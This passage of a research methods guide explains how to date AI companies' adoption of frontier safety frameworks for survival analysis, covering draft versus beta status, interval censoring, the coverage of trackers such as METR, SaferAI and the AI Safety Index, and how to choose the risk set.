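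However, OpenAI's beta already contained definite rules. It defined four levels of risk, from low to critical, for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. It also promised to repeat its evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

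OpenAI then applied the framework to its models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of version 2, lists six releases for which the company had published findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. METR notes that OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.

The November 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates version 2 to 15 April 2025, so the beta label lasted almost sixteen months. Despite the label, AGORA's archived copy of the framework by OpenAI (2023) gives 18 December 2023 as the date of both proposal and enactment.

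### Label or commitment

Three simple rules give these dates for the two companies:

| Rule | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Any public text counts | 18 December 2023 | 10 February 2025 |
| Drafts and beta versions don't count | 15 April 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| The company must say it will follow the text | 18 December 2023 | 20 August 2025 |

The second rule is easy to apply because the label is on the cover. It applies equally to both companies and moves both adoption dates later, OpenAI's by 484 days and xAI's by 191. The ten other companies on METR's list had all published by the end of March 2025, so OpenAI would fall from second adopter to eleventh. OpenAI would also count as missing the Paris deadline, even though it published the beta before the Seoul summit. A company could delay its recorded adoption indefinitely by keeping the "beta" label.

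Under the third rule, the coder looks for a commitment to use this particular text for models that the company is building or releasing. OpenAI's beta passes, because OpenAI said which models it could deploy and which it could develop further. xAI's draft probably fails, because it covered only models that xAI had not begun to develop and left the main thresholds blank. This reading is open to dispute, because the main rule in the previous section requires a policy to apply to the developer's future models and to commit it to some response, and xAI did write that it would shut down a system that made a catastrophe much more likely. But xAI wrote that it "expects" the text to apply and planned to replace it within three months, so it seems to have been describing a policy it meant to adopt later. The August date is the better main choice for xAI, and the researcher can rerun the analysis with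 the February date.

Trackers have been more lenient about drafts. METR counted xAI's draft as one of twelve published policies in March 2025. The July 2025 edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gave xAI a score of 5% when the company had published only the draft.

It is safer to code such cases from the framework's text and use the company's later behaviour as a check. OpenAI went on to use its framework, but nobody could have known in December 2023 what it would do in 2024. A company that releases no models for a year also has no opportunity to show that it uses its framework.

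### Dating Nvidia's document

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's framework and gives only one date for it, "Applicable from August 2025". But METR had already counted the document in its March 2025 report. Either Nvidia announced a starting date several months ahead, or it later replaced the file with a revised one.

A revision seems more likely, because METR's December 2025 edition newly credited Nvidia with covering accountability and a condition for halting development, and the August text covers both. Simkin and colleagues write that risk teams can intervene in development timelines and that Nvidia has mechanisms to pause development when necessary. Only a saved copy of the March file could confirm that these passages were new.

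The best evidence for the earliest possible date is an old copy of METR's list that includes Nvidia among the companies that had not yet published a framework. One database that stores this copy dates it to March 2025, and another dates it to November. Such storage dates are unreliable. For example, one search index dates the December edition of METR's *Common Elements* to August 2025, even though the text refers to a version of Google DeepMind's framework from 22 September.

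The contents of the old list are a better guide to its date. METR included xAI's draft, so this copy cannot be older than 10 February 2025. OpenAI's framework still had its beta label, which suggests a date before mid-April. METR's March report counts Nvidia as having published, so Nvidia's document must have appeared by 31 March.

A later copy of the list from METR includes Nvidia among the companies with published frameworks. That copy no longer lists xAI's framework as a draft, so it dates from August 2025 at the earliest. A researcher with only the two copies could narrow Nvidia's adoption only to a period of at least six months. The March report narrows that period to between 10 February and 31 March.

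The start of that period is less certain than the end, because METR may have taken some time to notice the document. Simkin and colleagues cite research from December 2024, which would rule out an earlier date if the first version included that citation. An archived copy of Nvidia's website without the document would be stronger evidence that it was not yet published than its absence from METR's list. The Internet Archive's first capture of the PDF could also make the latest possible date earlier.

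### Interval censoring

Nvidia's adoption date is interval-censored, which means the researcher knows that adoption happened between two dates but not on which day. Interval censoring is common when the evidence comes from archived web pages, because they show only that the document appeared sometime between one capture and the next.

Let L be the last month at the end of which the company certainly had no framework, and R the first month at the end of which it certainly had one. The probability that it adopted in between is the difference between the two survival probabilities:

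P(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R)

This is the company's contribution to the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset under the model. The researcher multiplies all the companies' contributions and finds the hazard that maximizes the product. If R is the month after L, the formula reduces to S(L) × h(R), the usual contribution of a company with a known adoption month. If the company never adopts during the study, there is no S(R) to subtract, so its contribution is S(L), as for any right-censored company.

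Suppose the hazard is 5% a month and a hypothetical company has no framework at the end of month 10 but has one at the end of month 14. The probability of not having adopted by the end of month t, S(t), is 0.599 for month 10 and 0.488 for month 14. The probability of adopting in months 11 to 14 is the difference, 0.111, and this is the company's contribution to the likelihood. The alternatives are to date adoption to the midpoint, month 12, or to month 14, when the document is first visible.

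| Treatment | Contribution | Value at a 5% hazard | Best-fitting hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | S(10) − S(14) | 0.111 | 8.1% |
| Midpoint | S(11) × h(12) | 0.028 | 8.3% |
| Latest month | S(13) × h(14) | 0.026 | 7.1% |

The last column shows the constant hazard estimated from this company alone. For the interval, the estimate is the value of h that maximizes the likelihood (1 − h)^10 − (1 − h)^14, which occurs when (1 − h)^4 = 10/14. For a single assigned month, the estimate is 1 divided by that month's number. The midpoint gives nearly the same estimate as the interval, while the latest month gives one more than a tenth lower.

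When most dates in a dataset are known, one company with an uncertain date makes little difference. Using the latest possible month for every uncertain date is riskier, because it can only make adoptions look later than they were. If archives save large companies' websites more often than small companies' websites, small companies will appear to adopt later even if they don't.

The midpoint works well here because the hazard is constant, but it works badly around a deadline. Suppose the hazard is 40% in month 11, when companies have promised to publish, and 5% in each of the next three months. The chance of adopting during the interval is now 0.486, of which month 11 accounts for 0.4. If a company adopted in the interval, there is an 82% chance that it did so in the deadline month, but the midpoint is still month 12.

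Ordinary logit software cannot use the interval directly, because it needs one row per company with a 1 in the last column. A researcher can instead write out the likelihood, or draw an adoption month at random from the interval using the model's probability for each month, refit the model and repeat this many times. The spread of the results then reflects the uncertainty about the date, which using the midpoint would ignore. Both methods assume that the timing of the saved copies is unrelated to the adoption. That would be false if, for example, people only saved a page after hearing that the company had published something.

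### Days and months

A table with one row per company per month is manageable and makes small dating errors harmless. For instance, xAI's two drafts both fall in February 2025, so either date gives the same row. Grouping by month also loses little information about the number of earlier adopters. Cohere announced its framework on 11 February, one day after the date on xAI's first draft, and could hardly have written a policy in response overnight.

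The larger loss is that a month doesn't show whether a company published before or after a deadline. The Paris summit took place in the week of 10 February, so a company that published two weeks late has the same adoption month as one that published on time. Nvidia might be such a case, since 19 of the 50 days on which it could have published are in February and 31 are in March. The midpoint is around 6 March and the latest date is 31 March, so a monthly table would record March under either convention, even though there is a substantial chance that Nvidia published in February. The interval formula allows for both months, with January as L and March as R, but it loses the information that Nvidia apparently had no framework on 10 February.

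It is therefore better to record exact dates and convert them to months for the analysis, because the day cannot be recovered if only the month was stored.

### A template for one entry

Each entry needs an event date, the earliest and latest possible dates, the status of the document, the address of an archived copy and the reason for the decision. Here are the entries for the three companies if the main rule requires a stated commitment:

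| Field | OpenAI | xAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event date | 18 December 2023 | 20 August 2025 | Unknown |
| Earliest possible date | 18 December 2023 | 20 August 2025 | 10 February 2025 |
| Latest possible date | 18 December 2023 | Date of first archived copy | 31 March 2025 |
| Document status | Beta, in use | Final | Final, probably revised later |
| Archived address | Saved copy of the beta | Saved copy of the August file | Saved copies of METR's list, METR's March report and Nvidia's file |
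| Reason | Sets binding rules for deployment and development | Covers current models and sets limits for release; the February draft does neither | Missing from METR's list after xAI's draft appeared, but counted in METR's March report |

The latest possible adoption date for xAI is uncertain because the "last updated" date shows when the company finished the file, which it may have put online some days later. If the first archived copy is from the same week, the difference is too small to matter.

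Every document should have its own entry, including those that the main rule rejects. xAI's February draft would then be recorded as a "draft", and a researcher who thinks it should count could change the rule without collecting the evidence again. Coders should also save each file to an archive on the day they read it, since a company can replace a PDF without changing its URL.

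## What METR, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index record

METR's list is the only public tracker of safety frameworks with a field for the date each company published one. SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, gives percentage scores to the text of frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades for their safety practices in six areas, one of which is frameworks. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded companies on whether they had kept the promises they made in Seoul. A researcher who treats these scores and grades as a record of adoption will misclassify some companies.

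### Which companies each tracker covers

Twenty-two companies appear in at least one of these four sources, and only five appear in all of them. The table below uses METR's list as of December 2025, the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored for SaferAI, the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, and the Midas Project's tracker as of February 2025.

| Companies | METR's list | SaferAI's paper | AI Safety Index | Midas tracker |
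|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Published | Scored | Included | Included |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Published | Scored | – | Included |
| Magic, Nvidia | Published | Scored | – | – |
| Mistral AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Not published | – | Included | Included |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Not published | – | – | Included |
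| 01.AI, MiniMax | Not published | – | – | – |
| IBM, Samsung | Separate note | – | – | Included |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | – | – | Included | – |

METR's list covers exactly the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, so they are missing even from the part of the list for companies without a framework. Their absence is therefore no evidence about what they have published.

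The Midas Project covered the sixteen original signatories but not the four that joined later, two of which, Magic and Nvidia, have frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published something, so readers cannot use their paper to identify companies that had published nothing.

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies for its AI Safety Index mainly by how capable their models are. For the summer 2026 edition, it used the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models, and evidence that a company was still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. The index grew from seven companies in summer 2025 to eight that winter and nine in summer 2026, when Mistral joined. It still leaves out seven of METR's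 twelve adopters, including Microsoft and Amazon. Each tracker uses its own criteria to include companies, so using any tracker's list as the study population would let those criteria affect the results.

### Publication dates

In December 2025, METR's list had a "Published" date for each of the twelve frameworks and a "Last updated" date for four of them. The "Published" date is the one to use for adoption. Plain-text copies of the page include both labels but not the dates, so it is safer to archive the list as a PDF or an image too.

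METR has since redesigned the page to show each policy's versions by month. It lists nine for Anthropic's policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. This is an improvement for event-history analysis because the first version now appears alongside every revision, which makes it harder to mistake a revision for the first version. Months are precise enough for the monthly table, but the exact day still has to come from the company.

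The list can lag behind the companies. One copy of METR's page, which a database dates to 10 June 2026, lists 3.1 as the newest version of Anthropic's policy, but METR now dates version 3.2 to April and version 3.3 to May. Either METR added them more than a month late, or the copy is older than the database indicates. A lag like this does not distort the date of a first adoption as long as METR enters the date the document was published, not the date it noticed the document.

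The AI Safety Index gives only the date each company last updated its framework. The table lists these dates next to the dates of first adoption, excluding xAI's draft.

| Company | First framework | "Last updated" in the summer 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 29 April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Before 21 May 2024 | 17 April 2026 |
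| Meta | By 31 March 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

A researcher who used the table's last column as adoption dates would rank OpenAI first, xAI second and Anthropic last of the five, although Anthropic was the first to adopt a framework. The error is systematic, because a company that adopted early has had more time to revise its framework and may also be more inclined to do so. The index lists two documents each for Anthropic and Meta, so the researcher would also have to choose which one to date. The table gives the date for Meta's newer Advanced AI Scaling Framework, while Meta's original Frontier AI Framework was last updated on 14 July 2025.

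Some of the Future of Life Institute's dates were also outdated. It collected evidence until 3 June 2026 but used version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, even though METR dates version 3.3 to May. For xAI it gives August 2025, although xAI released a revision under a new title later that year. It also dates the last update to the Seoul commitments to February 2026, but the latest change in the UK government's page history is the addition of signatories on 7 February 2025. The institute probably has the wrong year, unless the government changed the page again a year later.

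SaferAI's scores and the Midas Project's grades do not include publication dates for individual frameworks. A framework must exist before SaferAI can rate it, so the rating's release date can still serve as the latest possible adoption date.

### Evidence that a company has no framework

Companies seldom announce that they have no framework, so evidence that a company still had none on a known date usually comes from a tracker. A researcher needs that evidence to record the company as right-censored.

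In December 2025, METR listed six Seoul signatories that had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. An earlier copy of the list, from between February and April 2025, has the same six plus Nvidia. Comparing the two copies therefore gives one adoption, by Nvidia, and no change for the other six.

It is unclear whether METR still keeps this part of the list. The saved text of METR's redesigned page lists Anthropic's nine versions but no other company. METR is unlikely to have stopped tracking OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the page probably displays one company at a time and the saved copy includes only Anthropic. The six companies could be missing for the same reason, or METR could have removed them. Either way, their absence from the copy is not evidence that any of them has published a framework.

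The AI Safety Index has a better marker than its grades. Under the heading of information sharing, Future of Life Institute reports whether each company signed the Seoul commitments and whether it has published a framework. In the summer 2026 edition:

- Anthropic and Meta have signed, published and "substantially implemented" a framework;
- OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have signed and published, and are still implementing;
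- Z.ai and Mistral have signed but not published;
- DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, and the index says elsewhere that neither has a public framework.

Publication is easy to check, but the evidence of implementation is much weaker, since in Anthropic's case it comes from the company's own answer to a survey.

METR's list and the index together give different closing dates for different companies. Mistral and Z.ai had no framework on 3 June 2026, so their rows can run to the end of May 2026. For 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, the evidence stops in December 2025, so their last safe row is November. If the researcher closed the whole dataset in May 2026, these four companies would have 24 rows with an unchecked zero in the last column. The zeros may all be correct, but with only about a dozen adoptions in total, missing even one would matter. It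 is therefore better either to check the four companies' websites or to end their rows in November.

The Midas Project's tracker covers an earlier date, just after the Paris deadline. On 19 February 2025, the Midas Project announced that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−.

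The six Fs look like a count of non-adopters, since exactly six of the sixteen companies on METR's list from about the same time had no accepted framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, IBM and Samsung. But the announcement does not identify the companies that received an F, so the match could be a coincidence. The ten companies that fell short are clearly not all non-adopters, because they include Meta and xAI, which METR counted as having published, though xAI had only a draft. A study that defined adoption as fulfilling every component would have six adopters at that point, while one that used METR's list would have ten of the same sixteen companies. The two rules measure different things, and the Midas Project's requires more judgement, because someone must decide whether a vague threshold fulfils a promise to set one.

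### What SaferAI's percentages measure

SaferAI has rated companies since 2024. In July 2025 it assessed their frameworks against 65 criteria, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues also used 65 criteria in their December 2025 paper, which they revised in 2026. The online ratings changed again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

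On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the practice and 100% if its implementation is exemplary. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic has the highest score at 34%, Cohere has the lowest at 8%, and the median is 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues adapted the criteria from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

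A score of 0% on a criterion means that SaferAI read a company's framework and found nothing that met the criterion. A company without a framework has no score, and recording a zero for it would wrongly imply that SaferAI had assessed one. There is also no natural cutoff score for counting a text as a framework. A minimum of 10% would exclude Cohere. A minimum of 15% would also exclude Magic but keep Nvidia, although Magic's policy has more of METR's nine elements.

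The percentages also change for reasons unrelated to the companies. In an invented example, two frameworks are scored on three criteria, and each framework's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on those criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Framework A | Framework B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
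| Overall | | 26% | 26% | 41% |

The two frameworks have the same overall score. If the raters weight the first two criteria at 40% each, A's score falls to 24% and B's rises to 30%, even though the text of both frameworks is unchanged.

The last column works like the composite that Stelling and colleagues calculate for an imaginary company that matches the best of its peers on every criterion. This company scores 54% in one version of their paper and 51% in another. The composite uses the highest score for each criterion, so a change to one framework's score can move it. In the example, if the raters reread B and lower its score on the second criterion from 50% to 40%, the composite drops from 41% to 38%, and A's score does not change. A three-point fall in the composite could therefore come from a small correction to one framework's score, from new weights, or from a revised framework,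 and the two totals alone are not enough to tell which.

A third source of change is the evidence that raters accept. SaferAI no longer considers model cards or research papers, so a company whose best safety work was in its research papers could lose points in the later round without changing its framework.

SaferAI's scores are still the most detailed public measure of how strong the frameworks are and are worth including as a variable. For each score, the dataset should record the rating round, the version of the paper and the version of the framework that SaferAI read. Comparisons between companies are safest within one round. A change in score between rounds counts as a change in company policy only if the framework's text changed and the rating criteria did not.

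METR's *Common Elements* reports measure content more simply, with a yes or no for each entry. Besides the nine elements, the December 2025 edition tabulates the threats each policy covers. According to METR, eleven of the twelve policies, all but Cohere's, cover biological or chemical weapons. Only six cover the automation of AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. A researcher could use the table to test whether later adopters wrote narrower frameworks, provided the coding comes from the first version of each policy.

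### Grades for companies with no framework

The safety-framework grades in the AI Safety Index use SaferAI's four areas as their indicators. SaferAI also supplied the evidence it had gathered, though the institute's panel decided the grades. The two sources are not independent, so a researcher should not count a low SaferAI score and a low grade as two separate findings.

The next table compares the grades from summer 2026 with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025).

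| Company | Framework by June 2026? | Grade, summer 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | D+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not included | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral AI | No | Not included | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba each have a D− for safety frameworks without having published one, so the grade can't show whether a company has adopted one. Changes in the grade don't track adoption either. Between the two editions, xAI's grade fell even though it replaced its draft with a final framework, and Z.ai's rose even though it published no framework. A researcher who dated adoption by a company's first grade above an F would wrongly record an adoption by Z.ai in 2026.

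This can happen because the panel's reviewers receive a file of evidence on each company and may weight the indicators as they like. For reference, the file includes a summary of Chinese regulation and the voluntary commitments that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek signed in China. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. That cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek works under the same rules and has an F. The institute credits Z.ai with being more transparent than its Chinese peers, and some reviewers may have rewarded that.

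Averaging the reviewers' grades adds to the problem. The institute converts letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. Judging by the overall results, where 0.65 is an F and 0.87 is a D−, it rounds down to the nearest letter, so a D− requires an average of about 0.7. Suppose four reviewers graded Z.ai's framework, and one gave an F and three gave a D, which is worth 1. The average would be 0.75 and the published grade would be a D−, even though one reviewer thought a company with no framework should fail. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the disagreement. A grade can also change because different people gave it, since Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joined the panel for the 2026 edition and not every reviewer grades every area.

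The index is still useful because each edition has a firm cut-off date for evidence (8 November 2025 for winter 2025 and 3 June 2026 for the latest), which is needed for a right-censored entry. It also has long summaries of each framework, with page references. Its finding that four companies weakened their pledges to pause concerns revisions and does not affect their dates of first adoption.

### How twelve frameworks all came to date from 2025

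The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence that independent experts write for governments. According to its second key update, from November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frontier safety frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), in *Second key update*, summarised this as "12 companies have published their own frontier AI safety frameworks in 2025".

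The summary gives an exact number where the original gives a minimum, describes frameworks that companies had only announced as published, and changes "more than half" to all. The last change matters most because, if the twelve are the companies on METR's list, at least four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) published before 2025. The department revised its page on 1 June 2026 but kept the sentence.

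The choice of source changes the hazard. If the twenty Seoul signatories are the companies that could adopt, and four had adopted by the end of 2024 and eight more did so in 2025, the hazard for 2025 is 8/16, or 50%. If the department's sentence is the source, no company adopts before 2025, so the risk set at the start of that year has twenty members and the hazard is 12/20, or 60%. The bigger loss is that the second dataset has no companies that adopted before a summit asked them to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

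Specialists make similar slips. Stelling and colleagues write in their abstract that twelve companies published frameworks "following the AI Seoul Summit in 2024", but three of the twelve had published before it. The sentence is defensible if it refers to the versions they scored, which came later, but a reader who takes it literally will credit the summit with three adoptions that preceded it. Semafor described the frameworks in SaferAI's July 2025 round as published that year, which fits the current versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies but not the originals. The summer 2026 index grades nine companies but refers at one point to "the eight companies" and then names nine, presumably because the sentence was carried over from the previous edition.

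Most of these counts are correct but misdated. The dataset should therefore exclude any total that comes without a list of companies and a date for each.

### Which source to use for what

| Source | Companies | One entry | Dates | Editions | Use in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | Twenty Seoul signatories in December 2025 | A company's framework, and in the new design each version | First publication and last update, later the month of each version | Irregular updates | Adoption month, revisions, companies without a framework |
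| METR's *Common Elements* | Three adopters in 2024, twelve in 2025 | Whether a policy has an element | Date of the edition | August 2024, March and December 2025 | Latest possible adoption date, content |
| SaferAI's ratings, including Stelling and colleagues | Twelve adopters in the paper | A percentage for each of 65 criteria | Date of the rating | Several since 2024, most recently July 2026 | Strength of the text |
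| AI Safety Index, by Future of Life Institute | Nine companies in summer 2026 | A grade for each area, and whether a framework exists | Last update of each framework, cut-off date for evidence | Twice a year | Last date on which a company had no framework |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker, by The Midas Project | Sixteen original signatories | A grade for each company | Deadline of 10 February 2025 | February 2025 release | Fulfilment just after the Paris deadline |

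When sources disagree about the date of adoption, this order is a sensible default:

1. An archived copy of the company's own document, with the date of the capture.
2. The company's dated announcement, or the date printed in the document.
3. METR's list.
4. METR's *Common Elements* reports and SaferAI's ratings, as latest possible dates only.
5. News reports, abstracts and government summaries, as leads to follow up.

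The archived copy takes precedence over the printed date because the printed date may be that of a later revision. But if the company announced the framework two weeks before the first capture and no other evidence contradicts the announcement, the date of the announcement is the event date and the date of the capture is the latest possible date.

For companies that have not adopted a framework, the order of sources has to start with the trackers. These are METR's list for the Seoul signatories and the AI Safety Index's publication status for the nine companies it covers after December 2025. A search of the company's own website should confirm either one, since a tracker can miss a document that is in Korean or Chinese or was published without an announcement. For a framework's content, the company's text takes precedence over any rating of it.

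The researcher can use precedence to settle disagreements about facts, such as which version came out in May. Deciding whether IBM's post is a framework requires the coding rule instead, because METR and IBM do not dispute what the post contains. The researcher should apply that rule to the document even when all the trackers agree.

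## Which companies are at risk of adopting, and from when

DeepSeek has not published a safety framework. It would not appear in a study of the Seoul signatories, because it never signed, but a study of the most capable developers would count it in every month as a company that could have adopted a framework and did not. The two studies can therefore produce different hazard estimates from the same documents. The researcher needs a rule for which companies belong in the risk set and another for when each one enters and leaves it.

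### Four populations

The twenty Seoul signatories are the easiest population to use, because the list is public and METR recorded which of them had no framework in December 2025. The list does not include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance or DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba have none either, so leaving them out undercounts the Chinese companies without one.

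Companies chose whether to sign, and those that did promised to publish a framework. A company with no intention of writing one had good reason not to sign, so signatories were probably more likely to adopt than other developers. Magic published its policy in 2024 and apparently signed in February 2025, so it may have adopted before signing. Studying only signatories also makes it hard to estimate the effect of signing, because there are no other companies to compare them with.

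The researcher could instead include every company that has trained a model above a compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations in training) also used in the EU's AI Act. According to *Data on AI Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-4 was the first model of that size, in March 2023, and Epoch had identified more than 30 by June 2025. The researcher would have to turn this list of models into a list of companies. Epoch searched exhaustively through the recent releases of seven developers known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers more briefly, partly by comparing their models' benchmark scores with those of models known to exceed the threshold. Six of METR's twelve adopters (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver) are not among the seven, so the researcher would need separate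 evidence that each had trained a large enough model. This should be easy to find for Anthropic but may be impossible to find for a small developer that discloses little about training.

Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. In March 2024, Inflection AI claimed that its Inflection-2.5 model approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. Willison (2024) quoted the claim and remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's compute was public. If it was about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch's dataset *Compute-intensive models*, Inflection-2.5 used about 8.4 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold. Inflection still qualifies, because Epoch puts its earlier Inflection-2 above the threshold, but a company whose only model resembled Inflection-2.5 would not. Over time, a fixed threshold would also bring many companies well behind the frontier into the study population. Epoch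 AI warns of a similar problem for regulators who use a compute threshold, who must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising it.

One option is to include companies that have released a model near the frontier, a standard that moves as models improve. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. The AI Safety Index relies mainly on a leaderboard, so its choice of companies depends on when the leaderboard is checked. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on the day the Future of Life Institute checked, but released its V4 model after the cut-off for choosing companies. A ranking from 2026 would also exclude a company that was near the frontier in 2024 and then fell behind. It is safer to count a company as at risk from the release of its first qualifying model until there is evidence that it has stopped frontier development.

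The fourth option is to use whichever companies a tracker covers, which means adopting the tracker's selection rule. The table below compares the 2025 hazard across the populations. Five signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver) already had a framework when 2025 began, so seven of the twelve adoptions fall in that year.

| Population | Companies | Adopters by December 2025 | Hazard for 2025 | Who drops out |
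|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | 20 | 12 | 7/15 = 47% | Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek |
| Signatories plus Alibaba and DeepSeek | 22 | 12 | 7/17 = 41% | Baidu, ByteDance |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | No complete list | Unknown | Unknown | Companies with no documented large model |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 9 | 5 | 2/6 = 33% | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
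| SaferAI's paper | 12 | 12 | 7/7 = 100% | Every company without a framework |

### Why published frameworks are the wrong starting point

The hazard in the last row is 100% because of how the sample was selected. Stelling and colleagues chose their twelve companies because each had published a framework, which makes sense for comparing the texts. METR did the same in *Common Elements*. But if every company in the sample adopts by the end, the hazard must reach 100%, regardless of the companies' characteristics.

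Researchers also cannot use such a sample to explain why some companies never adopt. None of the twelve companies is Chinese, so a researcher who started from them could not discover that the Chinese signatories had all failed to publish a framework. Researchers can still use the sample to study what distinguishes early adopters from late ones, provided they describe the results as applying to adopters only.

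Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, discuss a similar problem in how researchers choose which policies to study. Most studies of diffusion among American states examine policies that many states adopted, which gives the literature a "pro-innovation bias". One exception they cite is a study of an interstate health care compact that only four states had joined at the time. Safety frameworks are likewise studied partly because a dozen companies have one, so their spread is weak evidence about how other voluntary safety measures would spread.

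The signatories are the right population for studying whether companies kept their Seoul promise. To study why frontier developers adopt frameworks, it is better to use companies that have released a model near the frontier, whether or not they signed, and to apply the same rule for when each one enters the risk set.

### When the clock starts

Mallinson and Jansa explain that diffusion researchers usually treat states as at risk only once one state has adopted, so the data begin with the first adoption. For safety frameworks, that was September 2023. The researcher could also count each company as at risk from when it signed the Seoul commitments, was founded or released its first frontier model.

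OpenAI and xAI show how much this matters. The table uses OpenAI's beta version of December 2023 and xAI's final version of August 2025.

| Clock start | OpenAI | xAI | Shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First framework, 19 September 2023 | 3 months | 23 months | OpenAI |
| Seoul signature, 21 May 2024 | Adopted before the start | 15 months | No comparison |
| Founding | At least 47 months | At most 32 months | xAI |
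| First model above 10^25 FLOP | 9 months | At least 12 months | OpenAI |
| First frontier model, if xAI's is Grok 3 | 9 months | 6 months | xAI |

The founding dates are approximate, but their order is reliable. xAI dates from 2023, according to Bernama's *Musk Says XAI To No Longer Operate As Separate Company* (2026). OpenAI existed by 2019, when Microsoft invested in it, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's merger decision *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. Measuring time from founding makes a young company look like a fast adopter, even if it copied a kind of policy that did not exist when older companies were the same age. OpenAI, for example, could hardly have adopted a frontier safety framework in 2019.

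The last two rows differ because xAI's first frontier model is debatable. xAI said that Grok 2, released in August 2024, used more training compute than GPT-4, so it passes the fixed threshold. It is harder to establish whether Grok 2 was among the top five models by compute at release. Grok 3, which *Compute-intensive models* dates to 17 February 2025 and puts at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is a much clearer case. If xAI's time at risk starts with Grok 3, xAI moves ahead of OpenAI. If its February draft also counts as adoption, xAI adopted a framework a week before its first frontier model.

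September 2023 is the best main choice for starting the clock. Summits and other companies' adoptions happen on calendar dates, and if the clock starts in the same month for every company, all the rows for February 2025 describe companies facing the same events. The researcher can still include a company's age, or the months since its first frontier model, as a predictor.

### Delayed entry

With a common clock, a company that starts building frontier models in 2024 enters late. Let e be the last month before it enters. If it adopts in month t, it contributes this to the likelihood:

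f(t) / S(e)

Here f(t) is the probability, seen from the start of the clock, of adopting in exactly month t, and S(e) is the survival function at the end of month e. Dividing by S(e) makes the probability conditional on the company having reached that point. The months before entry cancel out, which leaves:

(1 − h(e+1)) × … × (1 − h(t−1)) × h(t)

These are the company's monthly rows from e + 1 to t, so the researcher makes the correction by leaving out the earlier rows. With a hazard of 5% a month, a company that enters after month 12 and adopts in month 16 has f(16) = 0.023 and S(12) = 0.540, so it contributes f(16)/S(12) = 0.043. If it had not adopted by the last month observed, c, it would contribute S(c)/S(e).

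The formula also covers a company that became at risk before the study began. If OpenAI became at risk when it released GPT-4, it had been at risk for six months when the study began in September 2023, and it adopted in the ninth month, so it contributes f(9)/S(6) to the likelihood. The first six months cannot count as evidence of slow adoption, because the study would have excluded any company that adopted during them.

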